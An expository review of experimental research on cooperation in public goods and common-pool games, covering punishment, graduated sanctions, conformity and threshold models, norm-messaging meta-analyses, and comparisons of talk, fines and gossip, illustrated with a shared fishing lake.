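These experiments differ in group size, length, cost of punishment and much else, so when two results conflict, readers cannot tell which difference is responsible. Researchers usually change one feature at a time, which also hides effects that appear only when two features occur together. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, which covers 360 versions of the game, 7,100 online participants and 147,618 decisions. *Science* published the study in April 2026.

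The games varied in features such as group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds) and the return to each player from a token in the pot (0.06 to 0.7). They also varied in whether players could chat, reward one another and see one another's earnings, and whether they knew who had punished them and how many rounds remained. For every game with punishment, the researchers ran an otherwise identical game without it.

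The researchers collected the data in two waves. In the first, they spread 320 versions evenly over the range of possible games and ran each once, which covered many settings but measured each one imprecisely. In the second, they drew 40 new versions at random and ran each 8 to 12 times. They registered these versions and the number of games in advance, so they could not pick favourable settings afterwards.

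#### Normalised efficiency

A group's earnings in one version of the game are not comparable with those in another, because some versions offer far more to gain. Alsobay and colleagues therefore measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each group achieved:

normalised efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

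In Fehr and Gächter's game, four players who contribute nothing earn 80 tokens a round between them, and four who contribute everything earn 128. A group that earns 104 has achieved half of the possible gain, so it scores 0.5. Without punishment or rewards, the score equals the share of its tokens that the group contributes, so a group that contributes 80 percent scores 0.8. If its members then spend 2 tokens on punishment that destroys another 6, the score falls to 0.63. The score can fall below zero when a group contributes little and punishes a lot, and it can exceed 1 when members also reward each other.

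In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the tokens but lowered normalised efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, because players lost more through punishment than they gained from the extra contributions. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74 to 82 percent and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.056).

Punishment's effect on efficiency differed widely between settings. Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first wave's games into 20 clusters of similar design. Punishment raised efficiency by 43 percent (from 0.56 to 0.80) in the cluster where it helped most and lowered it by 44 percent (from 0.78 to 0.44) in the cluster where it did the most harm. In the second wave, the largest gain was 29 percent (from 0.63 to 0.81) and the largest loss was again 44 percent (from 0.72 to 0.40).

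The second-wave range is the better guide because it compares repeated runs of identical games. But the best and worst of 20 estimates always partly reflect chance. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between settings account for only a little over a third of the variation in these estimates, and sampling error for the rest. The range shows that the setting matters, but it probably overstates how much.

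#### The forecasting contest

If the differences between settings follow a pattern, it should be possible to predict what punishment will do in a new game. Alsobay and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the first wave and used them to predict the group's earnings with punishment in each game of the second. The predictions were based on the game's rules and the group's earnings without punishment. The researchers gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games.

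They scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average result from the first wave. The best model, a regression that allowed for interactions between pairs of features, scored 0.53. The academics' average forecast scored 0.02 and the public's 0.05, and none of the 553 people beat the model.

The contest involved predicting only 20 games, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. The statistical interval for its lead over the academics just includes zero. The model had also learned from the whole first wave. Still, knowing the literature on punishment gave the academics no visible advantage over the public, even though that literature had already identified many of the features that matter.

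#### Which features mattered

To find out which features the best model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the 20 test games and measured how much the model's errors grew.

| Feature | Growth in the model's error | Effect on group earnings when players can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Raises them |
| Tokens start in the pot, and players withdraw them | 18% | Raises them if players can withdraw any amount, lowers them if the choice is all or nothing |
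| Contributions of any size, or all or nothing | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depends on where the tokens start |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games raise them only if players can chat |
| Players see one another's earnings | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Weakens the benefit of longer games with chat |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Raises them |
| Damage per coin spent on punishment | About 0 | None that the model could use |

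Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, which keeps them from all punishing the same free rider or each leaving the punishment to others. This would fit the quorum model of Boyd and colleagues, in which people signal first and then punish together, but the experiment does not test this explanation. The ranking also does not show whether talk could replace punishment, a question researchers have examined by comparing the two in the same groups.

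In the new study, more rounds made punishment more worthwhile only in groups that could chat, which qualifies what Gächter, Renner and Sefton found. But its longest games had 30 rounds, so it cannot rule out a benefit that takes 50 rounds to appear.

More surprisingly, the forecasts hardly depended on whether a coin spent on punishment destroyed one coin or four. In the deterrence theory of Becker, and of Polinsky and Shavell, the size of the penalty is one of the two quantities that determine deterrence. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the strength of the punishment, or that their model may have learned accidental patterns from the first wave. The second possibility should be taken seriously because Ambrus and Greiner found that harsher punishment raised earnings when players had accurate information. Players can also make up for a weak punishment by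 buying more of it, which would make the effect of its strength harder to detect.

The study recruited all its participants from two online platforms, so it cannot show how the results would change in populations like those Herrmann and colleagues compared. The 14 features are also only some of those that might matter. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a large gap between such games and settings like vaccination or recycling. Almaatouq recommends that policymakers run this kind of experiment in their own setting. For a fishing village, the experiment would need a stock of fish that can run out, which none of the study's 360 versions had.

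### Sanctions that rise with each offence

Ostrom found that communities managing long-lived commons often punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily, a practice called graduated sanctioning. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested this practice in a laboratory common-pool resource game. They compared penalties that depended on a player's history of offences with strict penalties that did not. Some groups chose their type of sanction, while others had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better in the long term. There was only partial evidence that groups cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen themselves.

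The advantage of graduated sanctions is surprising, as an example from the lake shows. Suppose the village detects every case of overuse. A strict rule fines each offence 7 tons, and a graduated rule fines the first offence 2 tons, the second 7 and the third 12. The fines for three offences total 21 tons under either rule. But a first offence brings in 6 tons, so every user can profit from overusing the lake once under the graduated rule, and the strict rule would deter better if people cared only about money.

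Graduated fines help when some offences are mistakes or the warden misjudges a catch. A user who is wrongly fined loses 2 tons instead of 7 and has less reason to resent the neighbours. The angry players in Kamei and Tabero's study show why resentment matters, though van Klingeren and Buskens' comparison does not by itself establish that graduated sanctions work by reducing it.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

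In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that costly punishment, in which people give up something of their own to punish others, raises cooperation in the laboratory. But he argued that the experiments may show only that people have a taste for punishing free riders. Many researchers had concluded more broadly that individuals who punish at a loss to themselves sustain cooperation in real communities. Guala found little support for this in ethnographic accounts of small societies or in the history of common-pool institutions. Those communities mostly kept the burden on punishers small, through ridicule, gossip, collective decisions or paid officials.

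Ostrom's cases of users who hire a guard and the coordinated punishment that Boyd and colleagues model both fit Guala's description well, because in each case no single member bears most of the burden.

The 1999 version of Fehr and Gächter's paper also describes a real case, the American fuel shortage of 1979, when motorists got into fistfights with people who jumped the queue for petrol, and someone shot one of the queue-jumpers dead. The motorists were strangers who had little to gain from a fight. The case shows that people will punish at great risk to themselves, which Guala did not deny. It is weak evidence that such punishment keeps a queue in order without unacceptable harm.

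The Turkana of East Africa provide better evidence against Guala. They are herders with no central government, and they raid their neighbours for cattle in parties of several hundred men. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 raids and reported in 2011 that the community beat or fined men who deserted or showed cowardice. They concluded that punishment helps sustain large-scale cooperation without a state. But the Turkana punish collectively, so this case supports the claim that sanctions matter in small societies more than the claim that individuals take on the burden of punishing alone.

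Ethiopian forest groups are a closer parallel to the lake. Weber and colleagues cite work by Devesh Rustagi and colleagues, who measured how many members of each group were conditional cooperators and compared this with the state of the forest. They found that groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and that conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol. Patrolling is not punishment, but sanctions depend on it, and here individuals did give their own time to a task that benefits everyone.

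Researchers may seldom see costly punishment in the field because the threat alone prevents most violations, so its rarity does not settle the dispute. In the experiments, contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. A fairer test is to break a rule and watch what happens, as Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis did in the main underground station in Athens in an experiment published in 2012. Their actors broke two rules of conduct in front of passengers who did not know about the experiment. Only a minority of passengers enforced the rules, and passengers were less likely to react to violations of the better known rule.

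## How social influence spreads restraint or overuse

Even where few people enforce a rule, as in the Athens station, many may follow it because others do. People can pick up restraint or overuse from one another by copying whoever earns most, copying the majority, or holding back as long as enough others do. They may also respond to what others approve of, to persuasion, or to a leader who goes first. None of these influences inherently favours restraint.

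### Copying whoever earns most

Most of the models of sanctions described above assume that players copy successful neighbours. In the usual rule, one player compares earnings with another and copies the other's behaviour with a probability that rises with the difference:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/K)).

Here d is how much more the other player earned, and K measures how much error enters the decision. If both earned the same amount, the player copies the other half the time. If K is small, the player almost certainly copies someone who earned even slightly more.

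Over two seasons on the lake, an overuser always lands 10 tons more than a restrained neighbour, however many others overuse it. With K set at 5 tons, the restrained user has an 88 percent chance of copying the overuser, and the overuser has a 12 percent chance of copying the restrained user. Suppose that one randomly chosen user at a time compares catches with another, and that the lake is full at the start of each comparison. A single overuser then converts the whole group of five 86 percent of the time, while a single restrained user among four overusers converts the group about once in 3,400 attempts.

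Sanctions can reverse the spread of overuse, but the guaranteed fine of 7 tons that deters a user who calculates their own gain is too low when users copy the best earner. These users compare the overuser's 26 tons with the neighbours' 16, which the overuse has already reduced. After a 7-ton fine the overuser is still 3 tons ahead, so overuse keeps spreading unless the fine exceeds 10 tons.

The outcome also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Users who emptied their lake in one season and compared themselves with a more restrained village would copy its restraint after the third season, when its total catch had overtaken theirs, but by then their own lake would have no fish left to conserve.

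### Copying the majority

People who copy the majority ignore earnings. In a group of five fishers who all adopt the most common behaviour, everyone ends up restrained if three start out that way, but everyone ends up overfishing if only two do. People who see only their own contacts can also mistake a minority for the majority. Researchers have studied this error in simulations of resource users.

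Jiang, Li and Wang (2015) combined both kinds of copying in *Multiple effect of social influence on cooperation in interdependent network games*. They placed simulated players on two grids, each with at least 40,000 players. Neighbours on one grid played the prisoner's dilemma, and neighbours on the other played the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. With probability s, a player looked at five players in the matching position on the other grid and adopted their most common choice, apart from occasional random errors. Otherwise, the player compared earnings with one neighbour and followed the rule above.

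When s was 0.05, cooperation survived in the snowdrift game and almost vanished in the prisoner's dilemma. At 0.45 it died out in both, and above about 0.47 it took over both. In the runs with strong conformity, defectors spread at first, but the remaining cooperators formed clusters in the same places on both grids. Players in each cluster copied the majority in the matching cluster on the other grid, and the clusters grew until they merged.

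A moderate amount of conformity was therefore worse for cooperation than either a little or a lot. The threshold of 0.47 does not apply directly to a village, because it comes from one setting in which defecting against a cooperator yielded only 10 percent more than cooperating. With a larger temptation to defect, cooperation died out even when s was 0.5.

### Holding back if enough others do

Some people's restraint depends on how many others show it, and they differ in how many they need to see. Suppose each of the five users has a threshold, the number of others who must have shown restraint last season before that user will too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of model in 1978, using a crowd of potential rioters as the example.

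Suppose five users share a resource, and each holds back once a certain number of the others did so the season before. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the user with threshold 0 holds back in the first season whatever the others do. The user with threshold 1 joins in the second season, the user with threshold 2 in the third, and by the fifth season all five hold back.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the user whose threshold is 1, the user with threshold 0 still holds back, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two others hold back first.

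| Season | Restrained users, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Restrained users, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | The same group, if someone persuades one user with threshold 2 to hold back in seasons 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two villages differ in only one person's threshold, and only slightly, so the average is 2 in one and 2.2 in the other. Yet an outsider who saw five restrained users in one village and one in the other might conclude that the villagers had very different values. Influence amplifies what is already in a group, including small differences in its membership.

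The last column shows that brief persuasion can have a lasting effect. By the fourth season, the persuaded user sees two others holding back and needs no further persuasion. The group with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 also stays restrained if everyone starts out restrained, because each user then sees four others holding back. The group can settle at one restrained user or five, depending on its history.

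When restraint spreads slowly among people who share a lake, they can deplete the fish before everyone cuts back. For example, if one user takes 10 tons in the first season and the other four take 20 each, only 10 of the lake's 100 tons remain, and these grow to 20. The users would then have to stop fishing for three seasons to refill the lake.

### How many people cooperate conditionally

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured something close to these thresholds. They had 44 students in Zurich play the four-person game with 20 tokens once. Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary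 amounts. Any entry in the table could therefore count for real money, and because nobody played again, students had no reason to build a reputation.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Another 13 entered zero throughout. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and lowered them as it rose further, and three followed other patterns. Four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, and only 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

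Fischbacher and colleagues argued that this mixture could explain why contributions fall in repeated games. In a group with one free rider, three conditional cooperators might each give 90 percent of what the other members averaged in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, the other members average 6.7 from each cooperator's point of view, so each gives 6 in the next round. They then give 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3 tokens in the following rounds. Without the free rider, their contributions would fall more slowly, from 10 to 9 to 8.1.

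The sample is small and comes from one city, though the share of conditional cooperators differed little across the four countries Weber and colleagues studied. The predicted decline also fits the low last-round contributions Fehr and Gächter found in groups without punishment.

### Leading by example and persuasion

Fischbacher and colleagues point out that even a selfish player may gain by contributing if a conditional cooperator, who will respond in kind, moves afterwards. In their game, a leader who contributes one token loses 0.6 tokens, but gets back 0.4 for every extra token that followers contribute in response. The leader breaks even if the three followers together add 1.5 tokens.

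If half of people match the leader's contribution exactly, three followers include 1.5 matchers on average, so a selfish leader would just break even by contributing. In practice, most conditional cooperators give a little less than others do, so the leader would lose slightly. The group would gain 0.6 tokens from each token contributed, so leading by example is worthwhile for someone who also cares about the group. Some people will also follow a leader who contributes nothing.

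Persuasion can supply the first few cooperators when no leader steps forward. Jensen, Busch and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network*, tested mild persuasion with 100 students in Copenhagen, in four sessions of 25. In each round, every player needed to find the one other player who could answer a question. Sending an inquiry or a reply cost the sender 1 unit, and finding that player earned 10. Players could save money by ignoring the inquiries they received.

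In two sessions, stars on the screen marked six people whom each player might contact. The instructions explained that everyone would find their expert if all players followed the suggestion and helped one another. The stars disappeared after five rounds, but players still sent about half of their later inquiries to the people the stars had marked. By round 51, players in these sessions had earned about 40 units on average, compared with 18 and 23 in the sessions without stars.

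Players did better mainly because they sent more inquiries, so the suggestion seems to have led them to invest more in one another. But the evidence comes from only four groups, and the stars also helped players coordinate by showing them whom to contact. Persuading a fisher to give up a profitable catch is probably harder. Discussion among players is a richer form of persuasion, and researchers have tested it directly against fines.

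### Inner restraint against the pull of neighbours

The threshold example needs someone who holds back regardless of what others do. *Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks* (Madeo and Mocenni, 2020) models how such people might arise. Each player in a network plays a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour and can choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Players gradually move toward whatever earns more, which in this game always means less cooperation.

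Madeo and Mocenni call this pull "social influence". It is the material temptation of the dilemma itself, added up over all of a player's neighbours. A neighbour affects a player only through the payoffs, because each neighbour is another person to exploit or to fear. The term usually refers to copying, approval or persuasion, but their players do none of these.

Against it they set self-regulation, an inner tendency to cooperate. They represent it as a game that the player plays against himself or herself, with a strength β. Cooperating in this game pays, because a player who defects is also the victim. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, exploiting a cooperator pays 3 and being exploited costs 1. A player then becomes more cooperative whenever

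β(1 + x) > k(1 + y),

where x is the player's own level of cooperation, k the number of neighbours and y the neighbours' average cooperation.

With 10 neighbours, a player whose β is above 20 ends up cooperating fully, because the left-hand side is at least β and the right-hand side is at most 20. A player whose β is below 5 ends up defecting, because the left-hand side stays below 10, the right-hand side's minimum. Between 5 and 20, the outcome depends on the neighbours and on where the player starts. If every player's β is greater than k, a population that is already close to full cooperation reaches it.

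When the gain from defecting is the same whatever the neighbour does, as on the lake, the uncertain range disappears. Players cooperate if β exceeds the number of neighbours and defect otherwise.

Every link adds temptation, so people with few links cooperate more easily. Madeo and Mocenni simulated networks of 1,000 players with the same β. Cooperation was generally highest in networks where most players had few links and a handful had very many, and lowest where everyone had the same number. The well-connected players tended to defect, while the others tended to cooperate.

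The model gives precise conditions, but its main result follows closely from its assumption that players have an inner motive to cooperate. They cooperate when that motive is strong enough to outweigh the payoffs. Madeo and Mocenni did not measure the strength of the motive, β, in real people. In their example with an exploitation payoff of 3, players in the uncertain range are also more likely to defect when their neighbours cooperate, whereas half of Fischbacher's students did the opposite. When Madeo and Mocenni made being exploited the greater concern, cooperation by the neighbours encouraged cooperation.

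Madeo, Salvatore and colleagues (2021) extended the model in a sequel, *Modeling pluralism and self-regulation explains the emergence of cooperation in networked societies*. They divided the population into cultural groups and derived each group's β from its civicness, meaning how much its members value the rules of public life. After comparing the simulations with levels of cooperation observed in European regions, they concluded that these cultural differences made the model more realistic. They also found that loyalty to one's own group can greatly limit overall cooperation, which would be a problem on a lake shared by rival clans.

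### How cooperation and defection spread through networks

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people copy their friends or choose friends who already behave like them. Experimenters can separate the two because they control, or at least record, who meets whom. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, analysed an online game played in networks of about 20 people. In each round, a player either gave up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour received 100, or gave up nothing. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing.

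In some networks the links never changed. In others, after each round, the computer picked 10 or 30 percent of all pairs, showed one member of each pair what the other had done, and let that player make or break a link between them.

Jordan and colleagues found that both cooperation and defection spread in networks with fixed links. Across all three kinds of network, a defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about 3.5 times as high when all neighbours had cooperated as when none had. A cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about 15 times as high when all neighbours had defected as when none had. The difference suggests that defecting neighbours had more influence than cooperating ones, but the two figures come from separate regressions and the researchers did not test the difference between them.

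Defection spread from the start in every kind of network, but in the networks that changed fastest, cooperation became contagious only from about the fifth round. Until then, players were forming many new links, and defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these defectors wanted to attract new partners. This is supported by the finding that players who had just gained more neighbours were less influenced by their neighbours' example.

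Overall cooperation fell over time in the fixed networks and in those that changed slowly, and held up only in those that changed fastest. The result in the fastest-changing networks is weak evidence for influence alone, because cutting a link to a defector excludes them, which is an informal sanction. The fixed networks, where influence did not prevent the decline, are a better test of influence alone and a closer match for five households that share one lake and cannot choose their neighbours.

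Three earlier experiments with fixed networks had found that defection spread and cooperation did not. Jordan and colleagues point out that players in those experiments could see what their neighbours earned, whereas players in theirs could not. Seeing that defectors earned more may have outweighed a wish to match cooperative neighbours. This explanation fits the rule of copying the best earner, but nobody had yet tested it by changing only whether players could see earnings. If it is right, a village may spread overuse by publishing everyone's income from fishing, and restraint by publishing only who kept to the limit.

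### Energy reports and norm messages

Outside the laboratory, the most widely studied use of social influence is telling people how others behave. Such messages can convey what psychologists call a descriptive norm, which is what others do ("7 out of 10 of your neighbours took part"), or an injunctive norm, which is what others think people ought to do.

In 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues published an experiment that showed why the difference matters. According to the Decision Lab's *How Social Norms Messaging Reduced Energy Usage by up to 1.72 kWh/Day*, researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and told each household how its use compared with the neighbourhood average. Some households received only this descriptive message. Others also received a smiling face to show approval if they used less than average, or a frowning face to show disapproval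 if they used more.

Households that used more than average cut their consumption whether they received the comparison alone or with a face added, by up to 1.72 kilowatt-hours a day with the face. Those that had used less than average and received only the comparison increased their use by about 0.9 kilowatt-hours a day, having learned that they could use more and still be normal. Adding a smiling face prevented most of this increase. On the lake, a notice that the average catch is 14 tons might lead users who take 20 tons to take less and those who take 10 to take more.

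#### What the reports save

Utility companies then mailed similar reports on a large scale. In 2011, the economist Hunt Allcott analysed trials run by the company Opower with about 600,000 American households. The reports combined comparisons with neighbours, signs of approval and tips for saving energy. They reduced electricity use by 2 percent on average, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20 percent would. The heaviest tenth of users saved 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth 0.3 percent, so even the lightest users did not increase their use on average.

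Repeated reports seem to make the effect last longer. Allcott and Todd Rogers reported in 2014 that when households stopped receiving reports after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year. But *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, a wider review, describes the effects of behavioural programmes on household climate action as limited, with little impact after the programmes end.

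#### What remains after correcting for publication bias

Early reviews were optimistic. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior*, which covers experiments from 1975 to 2012, reports average electricity savings of 7.4 percent, but smaller savings in more rigorous studies. It also finds peer comparison less effective than individual energy audits.

Later reviews express effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the treated and control groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 estimates from 91 field studies of programmes without financial incentives and found an average d of 0.093. At that size, a randomly chosen treated household has a 54 percent chance of using less than the average untreated one, compared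 with 50 percent if the programme has no effect.

Even that figure may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 144 estimates with a set of statistical models that correct for this bias, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. The corrected average was zero, and the data were 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. For the 32 estimates of social comparison, d fell from 0.077 to 0.008, but the evidence for zero was weaker, with the data about 7 times as likely if the true average was zero.

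The correction relies heavily on small studies reporting larger effects than big ones. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but small programmes may also work better because their organisers put more effort into each household. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that use the link between study size and effect size, the overall d was 0.064 and the evidence favoured neither side. The estimate for social comparison was still close to zero, at 0.021.

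Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, reached a similar result for health. Their 89 trials, with 85,759 participants, tested messages such as telling doctors that most practices had cut antibiotic prescriptions. The average effect was d = 0.14 before correction for publication bias and 0.01 after it. No type of message, audience or behaviour stood out after the correction, but only four trials tested injunctive norms (what others approve of) alone. Few trials checked whether the message had changed what people believed about others, so when a message failed, it is usually unclear whether it left those beliefs unchanged or changed them without affecting behaviour. One unusually large effect came from a statewide media campaign on drinking that lasted 15 months, while many other trials sent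 a single message.

The most favourable recent review, *Behavioral, Information, and Monetary Interventions to Reduce Energy Consumption in Households* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2025), combined 192 studies of household energy use, including studies of financial incentives as well as social influence. It found a d of 0.22, or 0.13 after adjusting for small-study effects, which corresponds to savings of about 4 to 6 percent. Financial incentives had the largest average effect, and combining information with social comparison and motivation also worked well.

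These reviews conflict less with Allcott's 2 percent than they seem to. In the largest studies that Nisa and colleagues collected, the average d was 0.028 before correction, which would be a saving of about 1 percent by Khanna and colleagues' conversion. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs at least 40,100 observations to detect an effect of this size reliably, and fewer than half of the estimates from the largest studies came from trials that big. A large programme of repeated reports can therefore save 1 or 2 percent even though the average small trial shows no dependable effect. That can be worthwhile across a million households, but it would not be enough to protect the fish in a lake where users take twice the sustainable catch.

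Restraint is also easier to encourage in household energy use than in fishing a shared lake, because a family that uses less electricity pays a lower bill. *Behavioral interventions for waste reduction*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which college students who did not pay for their electricity received feedback on their use and information about norms. Their consumption rose slightly. These students had no financial reason to save, and a fisher who holds back loses income.

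## Talk, disapproval and fines compared in the same groups

Energy reports show what information about neighbours does on its own, and most punishment experiments do the same for fines. The results come from different people in different situations, so they cannot show which tool works better. Some researchers have therefore run the same game with talk, with fines and with both.

### Talk and fines in a common-pool game

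Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let some groups talk, let others fine one another, and let a third set do both. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the game and summarises the results of this line of experiments. Eight players each received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a shared resource and an outside activity with a fixed return, much as a fisher might divide a week between the lake and paid work. The resource gave a high return at first, but the return fell as the group put in more tokens. The net yield, which is what the group earned from the resource beyond what the same tokens would have earned outside, was highest when the eight players put in 36 tokens in total.

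The return is quadratic, so a group that puts in X tokens gets this share of the highest possible net yield:

X × (72 − X) / 1,296.

Players who care only about their own money put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in all, and get 39 percent of the most the resource could earn them in extra money. At 72 tokens it earns them nothing extra. Unlike the lake, this resource resets every round.

| Arrangement | Share of best net yield | Share left after fines and fees | Broken agreements |
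|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% | – |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| A conversation before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Imposed fines, one conversation | 85% | 67% | – |
| One conversation, then a vote for fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Groups that could fine but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither. Fines improved their use of the resource, but players lost 28 points of the yield to fines and the fees for imposing them. Players mostly fined heavy users, though some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. After one conversation, fines and fees used up 18 points, and after a conversation and a vote they used up only 3.

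Talk worked well even though nobody enforced the agreements and players still decided anonymously. It worked less well when players had more to gain by cheating. Groups that talked before every round reached 99 percent of the best possible yield when each player had 10 tokens, but 73 percent when each had 25. Ostrom compares this to the difference between farmers who cut trees with handsaws and farmers who own chain saws.

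Groups that voted for fines did best, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with. An experiment could separate this from the effect of choosing by drawing lots to decide whether each group's vote takes effect. Van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial evidence that choice helps.

### A resource that can run out

Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, made the comparison in a setting more like a real shared resource. Five people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which regrew at a rate that depended on how many were left. The screen started with 210 tokens, and a group that took them all at once collected little more than that, while a careful group could collect about 665 in four minutes. Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other emptied the screen in about 90 seconds.

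Some groups could exchange text messages before each four-minute period. They harvested more slowly and earned more, often by agreeing that nobody would touch the resource for a set time. Other groups could not talk, but players could pay one token to take two from another player. These groups' earnings fell, even before subtracting the losses from punishment.

The researchers also stopped groups from talking and fining halfway through some sessions. Groups that had only been able to talk earned about as much afterwards, while groups that had been able to do both earned less, but only if players had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishing people erodes the agreement, but the groups that used fines may be the ones whose agreements were already failing. The experiment had five or six groups in each version, too few to tell which explanation is right.

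Players who could not talk often said they had held back from punishing because they feared retaliation. Players who could talk did not mention this fear, and they punished others mainly for breaking the agreement.

### Chat and punishment in the public goods game

Earlier results also favour talk in games with no resource to deplete, and Alsobay and colleagues found that chat was the most important of the 14 features they varied. *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) tested what kind of talk is needed. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 experimental dollars each per round and a return of 0.4 per dollar contributed. Where punishment was possible, a player could spend 25 cents to reduce someone else's earnings by a dollar.

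Some groups met face to face for five minutes before the game, some met in an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7, and some could only type in the amounts they might contribute. A player earned 10 dollars a round if nobody contributed and 16 if everyone contributed everything.

| Communication | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, punishment | Earnings, no punishment | Earnings, punishment |
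|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.93 | 12.85 | 12.52 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 | 6.72 | 12.89 | 12.48 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 9.59 | 14.88 | 14.93 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 9.77 | 15.77 | 15.74 |

Groups without talk or punishment achieved 48% of the possible gain from cooperation, groups with only punishment 42%, and groups that met face to face 96%. Punishment raised contributions in groups that chatted, but the cost of punishing cancelled the gain. In face-to-face groups, there was almost nothing left for punishment to improve.

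Punishment seems to have kept contributions from falling between chats. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 9.33 to 7.75 over the first three rounds, rose to 9.42 after the second chat, fell to 6.92 before the third chat and then rose to 9.00. With punishment, they stayed above 9 until the last round. Fishers who meet often may therefore need fines less than fishers who meet once a year.

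### Disapproval and gossip

A fine also tells its target that someone disapproves. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, separated the effect of disapproval from that of the fine. Groups of four in the United States and France played ten rounds of the 20-token game without sanctions, ten with them and ten more without. In the middle rounds, some players could assign points that cut another player's income. Others could assign points that only expressed disapproval, which were free to assign and did not affect income.

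Contributions rose from 6.0 to 11.1 tokens with fines and from 6.6 to 9.0 with disapproval, an increase nearly half as large. Over the first five rounds, fines and disapproval raised contributions about equally, but players earned more with disapproval because the points did not reduce anyone's earnings. By the last of the ten rounds, contributions were clearly higher with fines, while earnings were similar. When the researchers removed the sanctions, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

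Disapproval seems to work partly as a warning that the person expressing it may contribute less next time. Strangers cannot follow up in this way, and players who met new partners every round contributed only 5.0 tokens when they could express disapproval, compared with 9.0 in fixed groups. But these players began meeting strangers in the same round in which they received their disapproval points, and Fehr and Gächter found that strangers contribute less anyway. The comparison therefore cannot show how much weaker disapproval itself is among strangers.

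Gossip spreads disapproval to people who were not present. In *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), 265 online participants played four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about a group member to that person's future partners, some could give up 1 point to remove 3 from another player, and others could do both or neither.

Players who could gossip contributed 7.4 points a round on average, and those who could not contributed 6.4, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The effect of punishment was smaller and not significant. Wu and colleagues also report that players earned 64.3 points in total when they could gossip and 55.9 when they could not. That average conceals a large difference between the four versions. The reported comparisons imply the following earnings:

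| | No gossip | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Punishment | 48.5 | 61.8 |

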